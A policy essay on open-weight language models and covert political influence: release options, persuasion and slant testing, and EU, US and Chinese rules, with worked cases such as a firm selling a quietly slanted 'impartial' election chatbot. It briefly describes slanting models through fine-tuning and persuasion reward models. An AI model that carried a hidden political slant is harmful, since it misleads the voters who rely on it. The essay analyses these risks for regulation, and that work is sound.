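Capable weights are already public, which matters a great deal to whether limits are justified. The timeline in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) runs from LLaMA in February 2023 to GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Even the models from 2024 write fluent propaganda. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. If only the United States restricted releases, developers elsewhere would probably build on Chinese models even more often, along with whatever official positions those models repeat. China might restrict its own companies too. Webster (2026) finds in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing wants both openness and control and hasn't decided how to balance them. Even if both countries restricted releases, existing copies would remain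 in use.

Withholding the next model could still help if it would persuade people much better than the last. The evidence for that is thin. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, far more training computation made models only slightly more persuasive, although differences in later training mattered more. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) compared models' ability to reverse an attitude:

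| Model | Access | Successful persuasion | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Hosted | 98.8% | 5.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Hosted | 98.8% | 4.87 |
| GLM-4.7 | Open-weight | 97.1% | 3.97 |
| GPT-5.2 | Hosted | 82.6% | 2.69 |

The open-weight model succeeded almost as often as the best hosted ones, though it shifted opinions less. The study's definition of persuasion includes changing another AI model's opinion, so the figures are better for comparing models than for predicting how voters would respond. There is little evidence in them that hosted models have a persuasive power that open ones lack.

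People also disagree about whether hosted providers deserve more trust. Anthropic and OpenAI have caught covert campaigns and published reports on them, but no developer can do this for private copies of its model. Yet users can't check a provider's hidden instructions. A voter in a country with a free press may reasonably trust a large company more than a model uploaded by a stranger, while an activist whose government can demand the company's records may reasonably trust the uploaded model more. A rule that left only hosted models would take that choice away from both of them.

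Personal models might protect people from a provider's slant, or they might leave people hearing only their own views. PRISM-X found that tuned models flattered people more, but no experiment has followed the politics of people who use a personal model for years. Being isolated in this way is a real concern, but it is a weak reason to limit releases to stop covert influence, because someone who trains a model to agree with them knows they have done so. A hosted service that remembers past conversations can also isolate them just as much.

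### Options between full release and none

*Beyond the Binary* proposes tiers of release rather than a simple choice between open and closed models, with greater openness for models whose developers have assessed the risks and demonstrated safety. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* would reserve the most intensive checks for releases that surpass the best closed models. Today's leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones, so they would not need those checks.

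In a staged release, the developer first offers the model on its own servers and publishes the weights only if no serious harm appears. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends this to every developer that plans to publish weights. OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2 differently in 2019, largely because it feared mass-produced disinformation. According to Kapoor and colleagues, it published four models of increasing size between February and November, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and found no evidence of misuse. This finding doesn't show that the delay prevented misuse, and OpenAI couldn't see how people used the copies they had downloaded.

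A hosted stage would show the developer how operators try to get around refusals, and would let outsiders look for slants. It wouldn't show what people will do once they can modify the model, and a propagandist could use last year's weights in the meantime. Six months of hosting, added to the current lag of about four months, would leave people who want their own model about ten months behind the best models. The delay would hardly matter to someone who wants short answers about family duty, but it would matter more to Gladstein's activists, who are waiting for small models to become good enough.

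A developer could instead give the weights only to vetted people. Meta tried this with LLaMA in 2023, when researchers had to fill in a form and accept a non-commercial licence. The weights leaked almost immediately, and one leak makes vetting pointless. The developer could keep the weights and let vetted people study and tune the model on its servers, which would protect the weights and still help some auditors. But this would hurt private users the most, because they would have to identify themselves, send their questions to the company and accept its rules, which is what they wanted a local copy to avoid. Independent research might suffer too. The essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* argues that safety researchers outside AI companies benefit from tuning models however they like and examining their internals.

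Withholding only the largest versions would restrict people at home less, since they can't run them anyway, but it would restrict communities and companies that own a server. It would also do little against propaganda, because a small model was probably enough for CopyCop, and a reward model can make a small model considerably more persuasive. The reward model and the thousands of measured opinion changes needed to train it are better candidates for withholding, because hardly anyone personalising a model needs a tool that predicts which reply will shift a stranger's politics.

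### Testing for persuasion and slant

Testing models for persuasion and political slant before release would burden private users least, but developers of open-weight models publish few such tests. Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model for home computers, in August 2026. Its model card, which Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B* page reproduces, lists tests covering harmful content, risky actions by agents, privacy, and severe dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. The safety policies in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* card cover child abuse, dangerous and sexually explicit content, hate speech and harassment. Neither list includes persuasion or political slant.

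The same is true of gpt-oss, an earlier release that OpenAI tested more thoroughly than usual. Before publishing it in August 2025, OpenAI checked for biological and chemical, cyber and self-improvement capabilities, according to its *gpt-oss model card*. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) explains that testing only the released version misses what attackers could do with fine-tuning. OpenAI therefore fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and tested the result. METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025) examined this method but did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that DeepSeek and Alibaba published similarly capable models within weeks, without comparable evaluations.

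Companies may test more than they publish. Meta said in 2025 that it had made Llama 4 more politically balanced, which would be difficult without measuring balance. Chinese developers have to test a model's answers to political questions before they offer it to the public in China, but those tests are used to enforce the government's limits, not to detect a slant in its favour.

Meta has already made the kind of comparison that Kapoor and colleagues ask for, though only in biology and chemistry. Muse Glimmer scored below the open-weight Kimi K3 on all six benchmarks, and Meta concluded that releasing it was unlikely to enable new threats. A developer could do the same for persuasion by tuning its model to persuade, as an attacker would, and comparing it with the best weights already available. The number of people needed to talk to each model is roughly:

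n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of people's answers and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. If σ is 25 points on a 100-point scale, detecting a three-point difference takes about 1,090 people per model, and a one-point difference takes 9,800. Adjusting for people's earlier opinions would reduce both numbers. A company that can train a large model can afford to recruit this many people, unlike a student who tunes one at home.

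Slant is easier to test, because an auditor needs only a few thousand answers and no volunteers. Requiring models to pass such a test could harm private users, however. Someone would have to define the political centre, and an openly religious model could fail for doing what its community built it to do. Publishing the results instead would avoid this, and would let a news site reject a model that a religious family might happily use.

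A developer's test also no longer applies once someone else modifies the model. *Responsibility follows control* proposes separate rules for whoever controls each decision, as states have for carmakers, drivers and bars. It would rarely block a release. Under these rules, the developer would publish tests of the original model, and a deployer would test the version it offers to readers. Someone who tunes a model for private use would not have to report anything.

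## What the law asks of developers, modifiers, hosts and deployers

Lawmakers have mostly regulated what people do with a model after its release, rather than the release of its weights. A developer that publishes an ordinary open-weight model has fairly light duties, someone who tunes it at home has almost none, and a company that offers it to the public as a chatbot has the most. That company usually has to tell people they are talking to an AI, but rarely has to disclose which side the AI's answers favour.

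The most detailed rules are in the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed some of those stages. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amending regulation's text.

The Act distinguishes a model from a system, which is a usable product such as a chatbot. The developer is the "provider" of the model. Anyone who offers a system under their own name is the "provider" of that system, even if they downloaded the model it runs on. The Act uses "deployer" in a narrower sense, to mean a person or organisation that uses a system for professional purposes. A news site that builds its own "ask about the election" box is therefore both provider and deployer.

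| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| EU ban on harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 |
| EU duties for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 (2 August 2027 for models already on the market) |
| Chinese labelling rules | 1 September 2025 |
| EU rules on political advertising | 10 October 2025 |
| EU duty to disclose chatbots and label AI text on public matters | 2 August 2026 |
| California's AI Transparency Act | 2 August 2026 |
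| EU duty to mark AI output | 2 August 2026 (2 December 2026 for systems already on the market) |
| California's rule for model repositories | 1 January 2027 |
| EU high-risk rules for systems meant to influence elections | 2 December 2027 |

### Developers

According to the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a model that generates language counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations. Even the small Llama 3.1 8B exceeds that threshold. The developer of a general-purpose model normally has to write technical documentation and give information to companies that build on the model.

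Open release removes much of this work. To qualify, according to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the licence must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the developer must publish the weights and information about the architecture. A foreign developer then doesn't need a representative in the EU either, according to *Navigating the AI Act* by the accountancy firm BDO. The developer still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. In the official template for that summary, developers list the most heavily scraped web domains, so a reader might spot a state broadcaster, but the list wouldn't show how the developer later trained the model to answer questions about Taiwan.

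Many downloadable models don't qualify for the exemption. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, a developer loses it by restricting commercial use or charging for the model. Llama 3.1 would probably not qualify, because Meta's licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for a separate licence.

The exemption also ends if a model presents "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion parameters for each token, so it would reach the threshold after about 16 trillion training tokens, roughly as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1. Developers of the largest open-weight models may therefore have the same duties as developers of hosted ones, including assessing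 and reducing serious risks.

Those duties could cover persuasion. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers of the most powerful models should assess. Meta declined to sign it. This part of the code doesn't cover the smaller models that people usually tune at home.

The American government considered restricting open weights and decided against it. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The report assessed the marginal risk of open weights and found too little evidence either to restrict them or to rule out future restrictions, so it recommended monitoring. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open releases,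 partly so that models based on American values would spread abroad.

Federal policy addresses slant in the language models the government buys. An executive order of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", directed agencies to buy only models that follow principles of truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality". That December, the White House budget office issued guidance telling agencies to put the principles into contracts. The order allows partisan judgements that the user asks for or can readily see, which is a sensible line between open personalisation and covert influence. But it also names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to keep out, so the government's politics help to define neutrality. The order doesn't apply to companies that don't sell to the government.

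In October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* that the proposal would exempt technology already public through open-source releases and simplify licensing for other open-source exports.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

Someone who changes a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is very large. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets the threshold at more than one third of the computation used to train the original. The same rule of thumb shows how high that is:

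operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on more than 15 trillion tokens, using about 7.5 × 10²³ operations. The threshold is one third of that, or 2.5 × 10²³. Fine-tuning the model on 10 million tokens, far more than most home users have, takes about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations (6 × 8 billion × 10 million), or about 1/500,000 of the threshold. A modifier would need about five trillion tokens to cross it.

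Modifiers who can't find out or estimate the original computation use a fixed figure instead. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* puts this figure at a third of 10²³ operations for ordinary general-purpose models and a third of 10²⁵ for those with systemic risk. The lower figure is still more than 60,000 times the computation that the 10 million tokens would take.

The threshold measures computation, which is a poor guide to political effect. In Waight and colleagues' experiment, 6,400 documents were enough to slant Llama 2 13B. If each had 1,000 tokens, the training took about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations, roughly 100,000 times fewer than the threshold. Merging models involves no training. The rule spares hobbyists and small companies paperwork they couldn't manage, but almost nobody who deliberately slants an existing model will become a provider under it.

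Modifiers can still become the provider of a system. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a company that modifies an existing generative system, for instance with new training data, and puts it into service under its own name is the provider of a new system, however little computation the modification took. The maker of a slanted adapter far too small to matter under the model rules can therefore fall under the chatbot rules if they turn it into a product.

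### Chatbots and published text in the EU

Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious. This duty covers bots on social networks but not autocomplete tools, although slanted autocomplete suggestions changed writers' opinions in several experiments. Under the guidelines, AI agents should also disclose on whose behalf they are acting, so an agent that argued with voters on behalf of a ministry would have to name the ministry.

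A second duty is to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. Grammar correction and translation are exempt, but summaries and substantially rewritten articles must be marked. The marks must be effective and robust as far as is technically feasible, which is a weak requirement for text because watermarks are easy to remove. The duty applies only to AI systems, so it doesn't cover developers who publish a model on its own, although they are best able to help because they could build a watermark into the weights. The European Commission only encourages them to do so.

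Open-source systems are not exempt from these rules, or from the third duty, which is to label AI-generated text published to inform people about matters of public interest. Those matters include local politics, and the text can contain opinions as well as facts. A property company that posts forty AI-written comments in favour of a car park would probably have to label them, although very short comments might not count. An answer that only the person who asked can see isn't published, so answers from the "ask about the election" box need no such label.

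Publishers can leave out the label if they meet two conditions:

- Someone with relevant knowledge has reviewed the substance of the text, including its facts, or an editor with the power to change or reject it has done so.
- A person or organisation takes legal responsibility for publishing it, and their identity and contact details are easy to find.

A spelling check doesn't count as review, and the exception no longer applies if anyone uses AI to change the substance afterwards. A newspaper that edits an AI draft properly can print it without a label. The librarian with the immigration handout could do the same after checking the facts, even if the slant remained. The second condition is harder for a covert campaign to meet because it has to name someone responsible, though it could name a front organisation.

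None of these disclosures has to mention a slant. As the law firm Paul, Weiss observes in *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content*, the rules require transparency about AI but don't restrict what people use it for. The law also doesn't require the kind of warning about one-sided arguments that made people harder to persuade in Orchinik and Rand's experiments.

### Manipulation, elections and political advertising

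The AI Act bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques whose "objective, or the effect" is to materially distort people's behaviour, as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. To be banned, the technique must also seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

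Political persuasion will rarely meet all these conditions. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) reads the guidelines as requiring an intention to cause significant physical, psychological or financial harm when a technique is purposefully manipulative. That seems narrower than the Act, which mentions effects as well as objectives, and the guidelines aren't binding. But even on the broader reading, it would be hard to prove that a chatbot harmed someone by making them slightly more supportive of a tax cut. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

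A more relevant category covers systems intended to influence elections or how people vote. The Act classifies these as high-risk, so a provider must assess their risks before putting them on the market. The European Commission's draft examples include a political actor's chatbot for winning over voters, an app that recommends parties, and a system that targets political advertisements. A tool that only drafts slogans for a party to review and publish is outside the category. The high-risk rules would therefore apply to an openly partisan chatbot but not to software that writes campaign text in bulk.

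General chatbots are a borderline case. The draft guidelines exclude those with enough safeguards, such as refusing to give voting advice or giving only neutral facts about the election. European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026) infers that a general chatbot without such safeguards could count as high-risk, and calls for a clearer rule. That reading would cover some providers who deny any political aim. The final guidelines are due by the end of 2026.

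The amending regulation moved the start of these rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A system on the market before then will be covered only if its provider later changes the design significantly. Someone who launches a slanted election chatbot in November 2027 could therefore avoid the high-risk rules until they make such a change.

The EU's regulation on political advertising fills part of the gap. It covers messages from political actors, and other messages designed to influence a vote or a law, when they are normally provided for pay or as part of a campaign. It doesn't cover unpaid personal opinions. Each advertisement must carry a label that names the sponsor. The regulation also restricts the use of personal data for targeting, and it bars advertising services from accepting most sponsors from outside the EU in the three months before a vote. If a party paid for favourable answers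 in a chatbot, the regulation would plausibly apply, although it was designed mainly for conventional advertisements.

### What American law allows

California's transparency law does not cover text. According to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), it applies to services with more than one million monthly users. These services must put hidden disclosures in AI-generated images, video and audio, let users add a visible one, and offer a free detection tool. The statutory text in Orrick's *California AI Transparency Act* confirms that the tool has to check only those three kinds of content. The state can seek civil penalties, but a misled user can't sue under this law. The law would not cover CopyCop's articles, but it might cover its deepfake videos if a large service made them.

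An older California law, in force since 2019, addresses covert influence more directly. It forbids using a bot to influence a vote while deliberately misleading people about its artificial identity. A bot that poses as a neighbour before a local election could break this law, but a chatbot that openly identifies itself as an AI would not, however slanted its answers.

The First Amendment limits how much further legislators can go. The Supreme Court protected anonymous political leaflets in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995) and Americans' right to receive foreign political propaganda in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI-made election content. A general ban on slanted chatbots would face similar objections. It is less certain that a chatbot's own answers count as speech. In May 2025, at an early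 stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat them as protected.

Commercial claims get less protection. If a company sells a chatbot as politically neutral after training it to favour one side, the Federal Trade Commission could treat the claim as deceptive. The agency would have to show that the claim was likely to mislead customers about something that mattered to them, which is easier than proving that anyone changed their vote.

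### What Chinese law requires

Chinese rules cover text as well. Since September 2025, services that generate content for the public have had to add visible labels in many cases and hidden labels in file metadata. Social platforms must check for these labels and warn readers about suspected AI content. The rules also forbid maliciously removing or forging labels.

These labels give readers in China some protection against undisclosed AI text, but the 2023 content rules require the text to follow the government's political line. Those rules apply only to models offered to the public in mainland China. A company in Brazil can therefore remove Qwen's political slant without breaking them, but a company that offered the corrected version in Shanghai would risk being shut down.

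### Hosts, platforms and licences

Repositories such as Hugging Face have few duties under the AI Act, because the company that develops and uploads a model is normally its provider. California will impose more duties from 1 January 2027. Mayer Brown (2025) explains that a site offering model weights to Californians must not knowingly make available a generative system that doesn't add the state's required disclosures to its output. Those disclosures apply to images, video and audio, so the rule seems not to affect repositories hosting text-only models. Because the rule covers only what a repository knowingly makes available, it also gives repositories little reason to inspect uploads. It could affect image generators much more, since anyone can delete the step that adds a disclosure and upload the result.

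The EU's Digital Services Act places broader duties on the largest social networks and search engines. Those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate. The European Commission expects machine-readable marks to help them find AI-generated disinformation. The Commission supervises these services and can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover, so they have a reason to act against coordinated accounts even if nobody can identify who runs the accounts. A town's planning page or a small news site is far below the user threshold, so these duties don't apply to it.

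Private contracts add some rules. Meta's terms for Llama 3.1 prohibit using it for disinformation or presenting its output as human-written. If CopyCop used Llama, as the evidence suggests, it broke those terms, but only Meta can enforce them. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence and Alibaba released Qwen2.5-7B under Apache 2.0, neither of which restricts how a model is used. Apache 2.0 does require anyone who redistributes a modified version to state that they changed the files, but this doesn't apply to someone who only lets people chat with the modified model on a website.

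Repositories' terms also let them remove models. Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan in 2022 after researchers objected to its abusive output. The model's maker had announced what it was trained on. A repository is less likely to find out that a tenancy-law assistant has a mild, undisclosed slant on housing policy.

### A person who tunes a private assistant

If the user with the elderly father lives in the EU and trains an adapter for Llama 3.1 8B on 300 religious answers about family duty, no rule limits how devout or partisan the assistant can be. The training is millions of times too small to make this person the provider of a model. The AI Act also exempts people from a deployer's duties when their use is purely personal and non-professional. It has no such exemption for providers of systems, but its definition of a provider involves offering a product under the maker's own name,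 which hardly describes someone with a nameless program on their own laptop.

Sharing the assistant adds few legal duties at first. Because an adapter uploaded to a repository is a component, the European Commission encourages measures to identify AI output but does not require them. The Llama licence requires the uploader to include a copy of the licence and put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name. Data-protection law could become a more serious problem if the owner trained the adapter on letters from relatives, because the law's exemption for household activities is unlikely to cover making the adapter public.

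The duties increase if the user opens a website where anyone can chat with the assistant. The user is then providing a system to the public, even if it's free, and has to disclose and mark it. Selling an AI-written newsletter about family policy would be professional use, so each issue would need a label unless the user checked its content and took responsibility for it under a public name. The columnist who tunes a model on old columns already meets both conditions. This seems fair, since the law does not regulate private beliefs but requires openness when the output reaches strangers.

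### A firm that quietly offers a slanted chatbot

Suppose a small European firm tunes Qwen2.5-7B to favour parties that oppose rent control, then sells it to local news sites as an impartial election assistant called "CivicGuide". The firm's training is far below the one-third threshold, but it has put a system on the market under its own name.

The firm behind CivicGuide can meet the transparency duties without revealing anything important. A notice tells readers that CivicGuide is an AI, and software marks its answers as AI-generated. The duty to label published text doesn't apply because the answers are private. The ban on manipulation probably doesn't apply either, because the firm wants to win votes, not harm its readers. From December 2027 the high-risk rules could apply, since the firm intends to influence an election. The firm would deny this, and an authority would need emails, training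 examples or a test of the model to prove the intent. If CivicGuide openly recommends parties, the high-risk rules apply anyway, unless the firm launched it before they took effect and never significantly redesigns it.

The firm is most legally vulnerable over its claim to be impartial. EU consumer law forbids misleading statements about a product's main characteristics, and political balance is plainly one for an election assistant. A consumer authority could compare a few thousand of the assistant's answers about each party with the original Qwen model's. It would only need to show that the firm had moved the model to one side and sold it as impartial, not define the exact political centre. If a party or landlords' association paid for the slant, the political-advertising rules could also require the firm to name the sponsor.

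National authorities would usually handle the case under the AI Act. The EU's AI Office has exclusive power over systems whose provider also developed the model, and over those built into the largest platforms, but this firm used someone else's model. Some countries were late in setting up their authorities, and the amending regulation cites this delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Anyone can complain to an authority, but most readers wouldn't suspect they had a reason to.

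The maximum fine for breaching the transparency duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small ones. A small firm with a turnover of €2 million a year would face at most €60,000, which a wealthy backer might be willing to pay to influence an election.

The firm would face even less legal risk in the United States. California's transparency law doesn't cover CivicGuide's text, and the bot law doesn't apply because readers know they are talking to an AI. A federal agency could refuse to buy CivicGuide, but local news sites could go on using it. The false claim of impartiality would again be the best basis for a case. If the firm dropped that claim and said nothing about politics, American regulators would have few grounds to act.

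### A covert operator abroad

The AI Act's labelling duty extends to organisations outside the EU that intend people in the EU to read their output. The European Commission's examples of text that needs a label include AI-generated articles on EU policy that a website posts without human review, much like CopyCop's. CopyCop's operator has been legally required to label such articles since August 2026, but a French authority can't inspect a server in Moscow or collect a fine there, and a campaign that forges documents won't comply voluntarily.

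American law has the same weakness. The Foreign Agents Registration Act requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign government to register and to label their material. The act is most useful against a foreign government's helpers inside the country. In February 2025 the attorney general disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and limited criminal charges under the act to cases resembling traditional espionage.

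Governments can still make such an operation harder to run. The US Treasury sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise in December 2024, and the EU sanctioned Dougan a year later. Both sets of sanctions freeze the target's assets and forbid people under each jurisdiction to provide the target with funds, and the American sanctions also forbid most other dealings with the target. An operator may lose a web host or a payment account as a result.

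The law has more power over contractors and companies with a local address. For example, the French advertising agency that ran fake news sites is established in the EU. If it published AI-written political articles today without labels or a proper editor, a French authority could investigate and fine it, whether it used a hosted model or ran one on its own server.
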